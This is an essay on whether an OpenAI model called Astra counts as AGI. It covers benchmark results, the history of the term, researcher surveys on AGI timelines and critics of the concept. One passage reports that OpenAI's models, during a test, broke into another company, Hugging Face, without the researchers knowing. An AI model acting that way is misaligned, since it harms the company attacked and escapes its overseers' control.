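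The video game task is a likely candidate, given Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 and the older Sol's win in a daily challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a game released after Sol's training data ended. But "almost any new video game" is a much wider category than turn-based puzzles and card games. On discovery, OpenAI reports that Astra helped prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers are at most 186 apart, down from the previous best bound of 240. This is a real mathematical advance, but it improves an existing result, and the list requires a discovery that changes a field.

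Failing Marcus's test is only weak evidence that Astra is not AGI, because the test is so hard. Only six of the tasks are below the highest level, so to pass, a system has to do at least two things that almost no human can. *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026) presents the list as a way of checking whether AI matches a well-educated adult, but very few well-educated adults could write an Oscar-winning screenplay. The four ordinary tasks are a more useful check. If Astra fails even two of them, as Marcus's estimate implies, that is a much better reason to doubt the claim than failure on the hardest tasks.

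Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales's AI institute, expected such failures. He told Information Age he would eat his hat if nobody found trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. He also said that ARC-AGI-3 measures only a specific part of intelligence. Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney objected to judging any model against AGI, because she thinks no definition of it is stable enough. If she is right, neither Brockman nor his critics can show whether Astra qualifies.

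### Other tests, and the markets

A general intelligence should do well on all kinds of tests, but independent results for Astra were uneven. It had the highest score of any model on Epoch's index. On the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, it scored 61 at launch, level with Sol and behind Claude Fable 5.1 at about 66. Artificial Analysis released a new version of its index on 7 September, in which the two leading models were tied. The disagreement between versions is a good reason not to rely heavily on any one index.

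The individual tests are more informative. Live Science reports that Astra ranked below Sol on GDPval-AA, a set of workplace tasks from 44 occupations, and did worse in customer support, scientific programming and reasoning over long documents. It improved a lot at using computers and made far fewer false statements. Astra therefore seems to have made very large gains in some areas and small losses in others, which is hard to reconcile with a general "step change".

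OpenAI's own figures cast doubt on whether Astra meets Brockman's earlier description of AGI as an AI that can do almost any intellectual task on a computer. Astra scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests business workflows that run across several applications. That was more than twice Sol's 18.1%. Benchmark designers choose hard tasks, so the score doesn't mean that Astra can do only 41% of office work, but it does suggest that Astra still fails at many ordinary computer tasks.

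Investors weren't persuaded either. Nvidia's shares fell 2% on the first trading day after Huang's post, though share prices move for many reasons. The economist Basil Halperin told Roytburg that inflation-adjusted interest rates are a better guide. Investors who expect AI to raise growth should also expect higher rates, and his rule of thumb is one percentage point for each extra point of growth. Growth of 10% a year would put inflation-adjusted rates near 10%. Rates have risen by three to four points since 2021, partly because of spending on data centres, but Astra added very little. Halperin also cited work by Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, who found that long-term US government bond yields fell slightly on average around major model releases.

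This is decent evidence that investors don't expect an economic transformation soon. It is weaker evidence about AGI itself, because a system could match people at most mental work and still spread slowly through the economy, as Narayanan would predict. Halperin was sure that AGI hadn't arrived, but his example came from the previous model, GPT-5.6, which moved his playlists from iTunes to Spotify after he had "babysat" it for three hours.

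### The case that AGI already exists

Some people disagree with the critics and think AGI arrived several years ago. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, and the AI researcher Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that it had arrived with large language models. Musser explains in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that this argument treats how general a system is as separate from how intelligent it is. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, whereas the first large language models were general even though they could barely hold a conversation. A 2026 article in Nature also argued that current models already have general intelligence.

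Agüera y Arcas argues that predicting the next word well in any text requires grammar and a great deal of knowledge about the world, so a model that masters language can attempt an unlimited range of tasks that nobody trained it for. One objection is that language and reasoning are separate in people, since someone who loses their language after a brain injury may still do mathematics or play chess. He replies that they are not separate in language models.

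His view also suggests an answer to the argument about continual learning. A person with severe amnesia can't form lasting memories and may be unable to hold a job, but we wouldn't normally say they lack general intelligence. If people can have general intelligence without being able to form lasting memories, it's unclear why machines would need that ability.

Joscha Bach, who worked on AGI long before companies adopted the term, answers that a truly intelligent system would have read far less than we have and would learn much better from it. This standard is coherent but well above human level. Ben Goertzel, another early AGI researcher, has used Astra and finds that it only does things he could do himself, though faster, and that it lacks a creative spark. But being able to do what he can do is almost a description of human-level ability, and requiring a creative spark would also disqualify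 a lot of people.

The case is stronger than its critics allow, and Forrester makes a fair point when it says they keep moving the goalposts towards superintelligence. But the argument doesn't help Brockman or Huang much. If generality is enough, AGI arrived with the early chatbots, years before Astra, and the September launch improved something that already existed. In that case, AGI's arrival didn't bring the automation of most work that OpenAI's Charter describes and that most forecasts are about. People who accept the argument still need another word for that event and another forecast of when it will happen.

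### Does Astra learn as people use it?

In August 2025, Altman set a more specific test, that a model keep learning from what it encounters after deployment. On Astra's launch page, OpenAI doesn't say that the model's weights change with use or that it gets better at a job the longer it does it.

The page does describe a change to how Astra remembers long tasks in Codex. Earlier models summarised their work each time the context window filled up, and each summary could leave out why a fix had failed. Astra can keep notes that carry over between windows without being repeatedly compressed, and it can search earlier windows for anything the notes missed. OpenAI introduced this as an experimental option and planned to make it the default within weeks.

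This deals with Patel's complaint about the summaries in Claude Code. A programmer who spends a week with Astra on one large project should notice the difference. But Altman's complaint was about the model itself, and he made it when ChatGPT was already saving notes.

Part of the confusion comes from the word "learn". In its July article, OpenAI describes Sol as much better at "learning over time" once it had access to its past reasoning, and Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize praised how efficiently Astra "learns". Both meant improvement within a game, which Astra is very good at, perhaps better than most people. OpenAI hasn't shown that any of this improvement lasts after the game ends.

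The public evidence since then hasn't changed this. OpenAI shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns before its planned release in October. The dots that run on Astra were three months old at the end of December, too new to show whether they get better at a job over time.

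## How AGI went from a fringe idea to a mainstream one

Few people used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" before the 2000s, but the ambition behind it is as old as AI research. The scientists who founded the field at Dartmouth College in 1956 hoped that machines could eventually simulate every feature of human intelligence. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that an "ultraintelligent" machine would be the last invention people needed to make, because it would invent everything after that.

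AI research promised much more than it delivered. Funding and reputations suffered in periods now known as AI winters, and researchers became wary of grand predictions. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) recounts its academic author's meeting with futurists less than ten years ago. A young woman sat down and immediately asked when the intelligence explosion would happen, which the author found too abrupt.

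### Where the term came from

Mark Gubrud, a researcher in Maryland, used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 article about nanotechnology and international security. He meant systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", that can reason with general knowledge, and that could do essentially any industrial or military job that would otherwise need human intelligence.

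The people who popularized the term didn't know about his article. Around 2002, Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book about machines with broad, human-level abilities, with the working title "Real AI". Goertzel explains in MIRI's *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013) that he found this title too provocative because narrow AI is also real. He emailed friends for suggestions, and Shane Legg, a former employee who later co-founded DeepMind, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence".

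Goertzel's *Who coined the term “AGI”?* explains why he and others didn't use "strong AI", the futurist Ray Kurzweil's term. "Strong AI" implied that existing systems were weak, and philosophers already used it for a claim about whether machines have minds. Goertzel liked the connection between "AGI" and the "g factor", the general ability that IQ tests are supposed to measure. But he admitted that "intelligence" is poorly defined and that no real system will ever be completely general. People were still arguing about both problems when OpenAI released Astra.

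In *Artificial general intelligence*, Goertzel and Pennachin (2007) wrote that research into general intelligence had "kept a very low profile" and had never had a name. Its supporters held a workshop near Washington in 2006 and their first full conference in Memphis in 2008.

### Eye-rolling at conferences

Goertzel told Musser that in the 1990s people thought you were "a nutcase" if you talked about building real thinking machines. Legg told MIT Technology Review in 2020 that talking about AGI in the early 2000s put you on the "lunatic fringe", and that DeepMind's founders still got a lot of eye-rolling in 2010. Altman has said that people thought OpenAI was crazy when it announced in 2015 that it would work on AGI.

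These men may exaggerate how isolated they were, since their story is better if everyone laughed at them and they turned out to be right. But their account has some independent support. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom surveyed AI researchers in 2012 and 2013, and wrote in *Future progress in artificial intelligence* that some people were intensely concerned about human-level machines while others ignored the subject or considered it science fiction.

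Their respondents typically gave such machines a 50% chance of arriving by some date between 2040 and 2050. According to *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017), 72 of the 170 people who answered had attended an AGI conference, and only 29 were among the 100 most cited researchers in AI. The AGI group was the most eager to take part and usually gave earlier dates, so the survey reflects the views of people already interested in AGI more than those of the field as a whole.

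Some of the dismissal was about AGI's timing and danger, not the goal itself. In 2015 Andrew Ng, a leading machine-learning researcher, compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Yet about ten years earlier he had helped organise a workshop on human-level AI at NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, and in *Artificial General Intelligence* he calls AGI one of the grandest challenges of our time. In 2016, when the research project AI Impacts first surveyed researchers who had published at two leading conferences, their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2061. Ordinary researchers evidently thought this was quite likely to happen in the 21st century, though it was unusual to say so or to work on it directly.

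### From GPT-3 to the extinction statement

GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in 2020, could write on almost any subject and learn new tasks in context. It persuaded some people in the industry that scaling might lead to AGI, but many others weren't convinced. In 2022 DeepMind released Gato, a single model that could play video games, caption images and control a robot arm. Scientific American's *Artificial General Intelligence Is Not as Imminent as You Might Think* argued that the newest systems were "still stymied by the same old problems". When AI Impacts repeated its survey that summer, the researchers' predicted date had moved by only a year or two since 2016.

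ChatGPT came out that November and reached a million users in five days. Netflix had taken more than three years to do the same, according to StationLM's *The Last Invention*, a transcript of a podcast on the history of AI. The model behind ChatGPT was only a modest advance on earlier versions of GPT-3, but now anyone could try such a model.

GPT-4 followed in March 2023. Within days, Microsoft researchers argued in "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence" that it could reasonably count as an early, incomplete AGI. They had given it problems in mathematics, programming, law and medicine, and had asked it to draw a unicorn in code. Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor, and outsiders couldn't check many of the results because the team had used an early version of the model. The paper also lists what GPT-4 lacked, including long-term memory and continual learning. Altman pointed to the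 same gap in GPT-5 more than two years later.

Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped make modern neural networks possible, left Google that May so that he could speak freely about the risks. He had thought that machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but he changed his mind, partly because copies of a digital model can share what they learn. Patel later based his hopes for continual learning on the same point.

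Later in May, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, like preventing pandemics and nuclear war. The signatures of Hinton, Bengio, Hassabis, Altman and Amodei showed that leading researchers took the danger seriously. The statement doesn't mention AGI or give a date, which made it easier for people with very different timelines to sign.

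### Newspapers and governments

Governments soon took up the subject. In November 2023 Britain held an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, where participating countries agreed that the most advanced models might cause catastrophic harm. A year later, a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI, treating it as something a country could build before a rival did.

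Two New York Times columnists brought the argument to general readers in March 2025. Ezra Klein said that people from AI labs and government kept telling him AGI was about to arrive, and he interviewed Ben Buchanan, President Biden's former adviser on AI. Kevin Roose wrote that one or more companies would probably claim to have built AGI in 2026 or 2027. He expected people to argue about whether it was "real" AGI, but thought this would matter less than humans losing their monopoly on human-level intelligence.

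Roose was right about the claim and the arguments. This is only weak evidence for short timelines, because a company can claim to have AGI without having it. Klein's evidence was also partly second-hand. People inside the laboratories knew about unreleased models, but many had money and careers at stake.

### How researchers' forecasts changed

AI Impacts has run the longest series of surveys on when AGI will arrive. The surveys ask when there will be "high-level machine intelligence", meaning that "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents are told to ignore tasks where being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, and to consider when such machines will be feasible, even if nobody adopts them. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the paper on the first survey, explains that the definition was meant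 to capture what people mean by "human-level" or "general" AI.

AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* lists the size of each survey. The dates below come from the survey papers and from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian report on the latest survey. AI Impacts ran that survey in December 2024 but published it only in September 2026.

| Survey | Researchers in the survey | 50% chance that machines can do every task | 50% chance that every occupation can be automated |
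|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | not given here |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

Portfolio gives 2059 for the 2022 survey, a small difference that doesn't affect the trend. The predicted wait for machines that can do every task fell by 27 years, from 45 in 2016 to 18 in 2024. Eight of those years passed between the two forecasts, and the predicted date moved 19 years earlier.

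In the 2023 survey, 2047 is the year when the researchers' combined forecast reaches 50%, which is not quite the median researcher's answer, as people often call it. Of the 2,778 people surveyed, 1,714 answered the question behind this forecast. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) describes how the team fitted a probability curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. If three researchers put the chance by 2047 at 90%, 40% and 20%, the average is 50%, even though only one of them thinks it more likely than not. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, explains that fitting the curves and combining them both involve judgement. People who quote only the 2047 date also leave out the forecast's 10% chance by 2027.

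The last column of the table is a bigger problem. Researchers predict that it will become possible to automate every occupation 56 years after machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. But occupations are made of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation too. Portfolio reports that the survey team doesn't know why the gap is so large, though differences in wording may explain part of it. People may imagine separate tasks when asked about tasks, but a surgeon or a teacher when asked about occupations.

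So the surveys are poor evidence for any particular date. They are better evidence of a change in opinion, because AI Impacts has kept the wording nearly the same and both dates have moved earlier since 2022. Some of that might come from a change in who answered. In 2023 AI Impacts began inviting authors from six publication venues instead of two, according to its *FAQ*. But the 2024 survey also used six, and its date was another five years earlier.

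Only about 10% of the researchers invited in 2024 replied. If people who find AGI plausible are more likely to answer, the dates are too early for the field as a whole. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists this kind of selection among the known weaknesses of expert surveys. On the other hand, the leading companies now publish less, so their staff, who tend to expect faster progress, are probably under-represented. The answers were also more than 18 months old when they were published, so they don't reflect how researchers reacted to the models of 2025 and 2026.

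### Why most researchers can doubt scaling and still expect AGI

In a survey published in March 2025 by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a leading academic society, 76% of 475 respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Goforth's *Is Artificial General Intelligence Around the Corner?* reposts a New York Times passage that cites this survey and says claims that AGI is imminent rest on "statistical extrapolations — and wishful thinking".

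But the AAAI asked whether scaling would produce AGI, while AI Impacts asked when AGI would arrive. Suppose a researcher thinks scaling has a 20% chance of producing AGI by 2042. If it fails, she gives a 40% chance that somebody will find whatever else is needed by then. Her total is 20% + (80% × 40%), or 52%. She would tell the AAAI that scaling is unlikely to work and tell AI Impacts that AGI will more likely than not arrive by 2042. Hassabis, for example, says nobody has solved continual learning but still expects AGI within a few years.

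In a small survey from October 2026, the news site Cybernews asked 103 researchers when they expected AGI and whether it needed a fundamental breakthrough. It defined AGI as a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it wasn't trained for. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 22.3% said AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years, and 19.4% in three to five, for a total of 66%. But 52.4% thought it needed a fundamental breakthrough. Since the two groups add up to more than 100%, at least 18% of the researchers must belong to both.

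These people presumably expect the breakthrough soon. The sample is too small to represent the field, but it shows that some researchers hold this combination of views. So the AAAI result isn't a forecast of long timelines, even if many respondents would also give late dates.

"Current approaches" is vague as well. A researcher might have meant only larger pretraining runs, or might have included reinforcement learning and external memory. If a company adds nightly updates to a language model and it then becomes AGI, people could reasonably disagree about whether the 76% were wrong.

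### From "proven wrong" to the Security Council

After GPT-5's mixed reception in August 2025, some US officials treated the question as settled. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that the idea of imminent AGI had been a harmful distraction and was now effectively proven wrong. David Sacks, who led the administration's AI policy, said the "doomer" stories were wrong because no leading model had improved itself and left the others behind. Sacks had a point about the fastest forecasts, and Greenblatt also lowered his odds of very early automation that month. But Krishnan's claim went much too far, because one model that matched the trend couldn't rule out AGI within a few years.

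A September 2026 Bloomberg article, published in Greek by Insider.gr, says that for most of the previous two years the people who predict disaster from AI seemed to be losing the argument. Then in late July OpenAI revealed that during a test its models had broken into another company, Hugging Face, without the researchers running the test knowing. In September an Anthropic researcher resigned, saying that the leading companies were gambling with people's lives. The head of one of Anthropic's safety teams publicly put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at above 10%. Employees also wrote an open letter, and on 23 September Altman and Amodei briefed the UN Security Council.

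Much of this attention was about safety. An AI agent that breaks into a company is dangerous whether or not it counts as AGI, and the break-in is little evidence of whether it could learn a job. Still, officials found it harder to dismiss the subject as science fiction. *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Entered the Mainstream* (Smith, 2026) reports that the expert panel behind AI100, a Stanford-based study published every five years, concluded in its 2026 edition that risks "once seen as pure science fiction are now emerging".

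By November the warnings were more urgent. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Paul Christiano, who sits on OpenAI's board but was speaking for himself. He sees a "reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster will kill very large numbers of people or the government will be overthrown. The magazine says that fearing a disaster this soon is an outlier view even among people who worry about AI. It adds that these people are a small circle whose premises many others dispute, though some former sceptics have partly changed their minds.

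AI researchers remain divided over how fast AI should develop. In AI Impacts' 2024 survey, 34% wanted AI to develop faster over the next five years, 34% wanted it to develop more slowly, and 29% preferred the current pace. The median estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction, or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power, was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier. But Portfolio also describes a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. These findings are compatible, because someone can be alarmed by a 10% chance of disaster and still worry more about faked videos or lost jobs.

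### Why the subject became respectable

The simplest explanation is that people changed their minds because AI improved. The dates predicted in the AI Impacts survey barely moved between 2016 and 2022, then moved 13 years earlier between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, when ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out. Researchers also gave earlier dates for many specific tasks, which would fit if they were reacting to what models could do. But publicity about AGI increased at the same time, so we can't tell from the timing how much of the shift came from evidence and how much from publicity.

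Another explanation is that companies gained from promoting AGI. In August 2025, OpenAI was preparing a share sale that would value it at $500 billion. That month, *OpenAI CEO Says 'AGI' Term Losing Relevance* (Sun, 2025) quoted the analyst Nick Patience, who called AGI "a bit of a distraction" and said that the people promoting it are the ones who have to keep raising huge sums from investors. The promise of a machine that can do most jobs is a good way to raise money, which pays for the announcements and products that keep AGI in the news.

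This explains the attention better than it explains researchers' forecasts. Most people in the AI Impacts surveys have no shares in OpenAI, and company staff are probably under-represented. Money may still influence opinion within the industry. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers, held in August and September 2025. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than people at the leading companies. The companies' researchers have more to gain from believing in it, but they also see unreleased models, and the interviews can't separate these two influences. Even so, 20 of the 25 named automated AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks.

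A third possibility is that AGI came to seem closer because its definition loosened. Tech Policy Press' *The Myth of AGI* argues that definitions mostly suit the economic interests of the companies trying to build it. The best example is a leaked agreement in which Microsoft and OpenAI defined AGI as a system that could generate $100 billion in profit. A very successful but fairly narrow product might meet that definition while being nothing like the machine Gubrud described in 1997.

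A looser definition probably helps explain why more than a fifth of the researchers in the Cybernews survey said AGI already existed. It can't explain the change in the AI Impacts dates, because AI Impacts has used the same extremely demanding definition since 2016. But some people also use the term in a stricter sense. Agüera y Arcas told Musser that many people now say "AGI" when they mean superintelligence, which makes AGI seem further away.

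 These explanations compete mainly when people use one to dismiss the others. A company can profit from a claim that is also true.

### Critics of the idea itself

Some critics object to the concept of AGI, whatever the timeline. In *How AGI became the most consequential conspiracy theory of our time*, Heaven (2025) calls a machine that is smarter than people and can do everything "a dream, unmoored from reality". He had reported on AI for more than a decade and watched the idea spread from the fringes of the field. In *Are you feeling it?*, leaf.dance's repost of the article, Shannon Vallor, who studies the ethics of technology at the University of Edinburgh, says it is normal for people to hear that some technology is the future, but that computers and the internet already existed when people said this about them, and AGI doesn't.

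The comparison with a conspiracy theory is fair to people who keep postponing AGI and never say what would prove them wrong, but not to forecasters who name a test and a date. Patel's bet on his business's taxes could be proved wrong in 2028, and Khoja's forecast of a model scoring above 95% on the ten-ability definition could also be proved wrong. Vallor's point is a good reason for caution, but it would also have applied to aeroplanes in 1900, a few years before the first one flew.

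The AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, makes a different criticism in *The AGI Mythology*. It argues that the people who warn most loudly about existential risk have done as much as anyone to speed up the industry. This is partly true, since OpenAI's founders said they wanted to make AGI safe, and their company set off much of the race. But the effects of the warnings don't show that they are false or insincere, and Hinton gave up his job at Google to make his.

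Other critics think AGI is a bad target for research even if it is possible. In a 2025 paper, Borhane Blili-Hamelin and colleagues urged researchers to stop treating it as the field's "north-star goal", partly because the term creates an illusion of agreement about what they are trying to build. Many researchers seem to have similar priorities. In the AAAI survey, 77% of respondents prioritized designing systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits over pursuing AGI directly.

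Patience, the analyst Sun quotes, would rather talk about specific capabilities. This works well for continual learning, because researchers can measure how much a model forgets without agreeing on what AGI is. It works less well for a government that wants to know when machines might take over most office work, since that depends on how a range of abilities work together. Altman suggested a compromise in November 2024, when he said OpenAI preferred to describe progress in levels because asking whether a system is AGI had become "too coarse". Levels would make gradual progress easier to describe, but somebody would still have to define them, and a company that sells the models has an interest in how they are defined.
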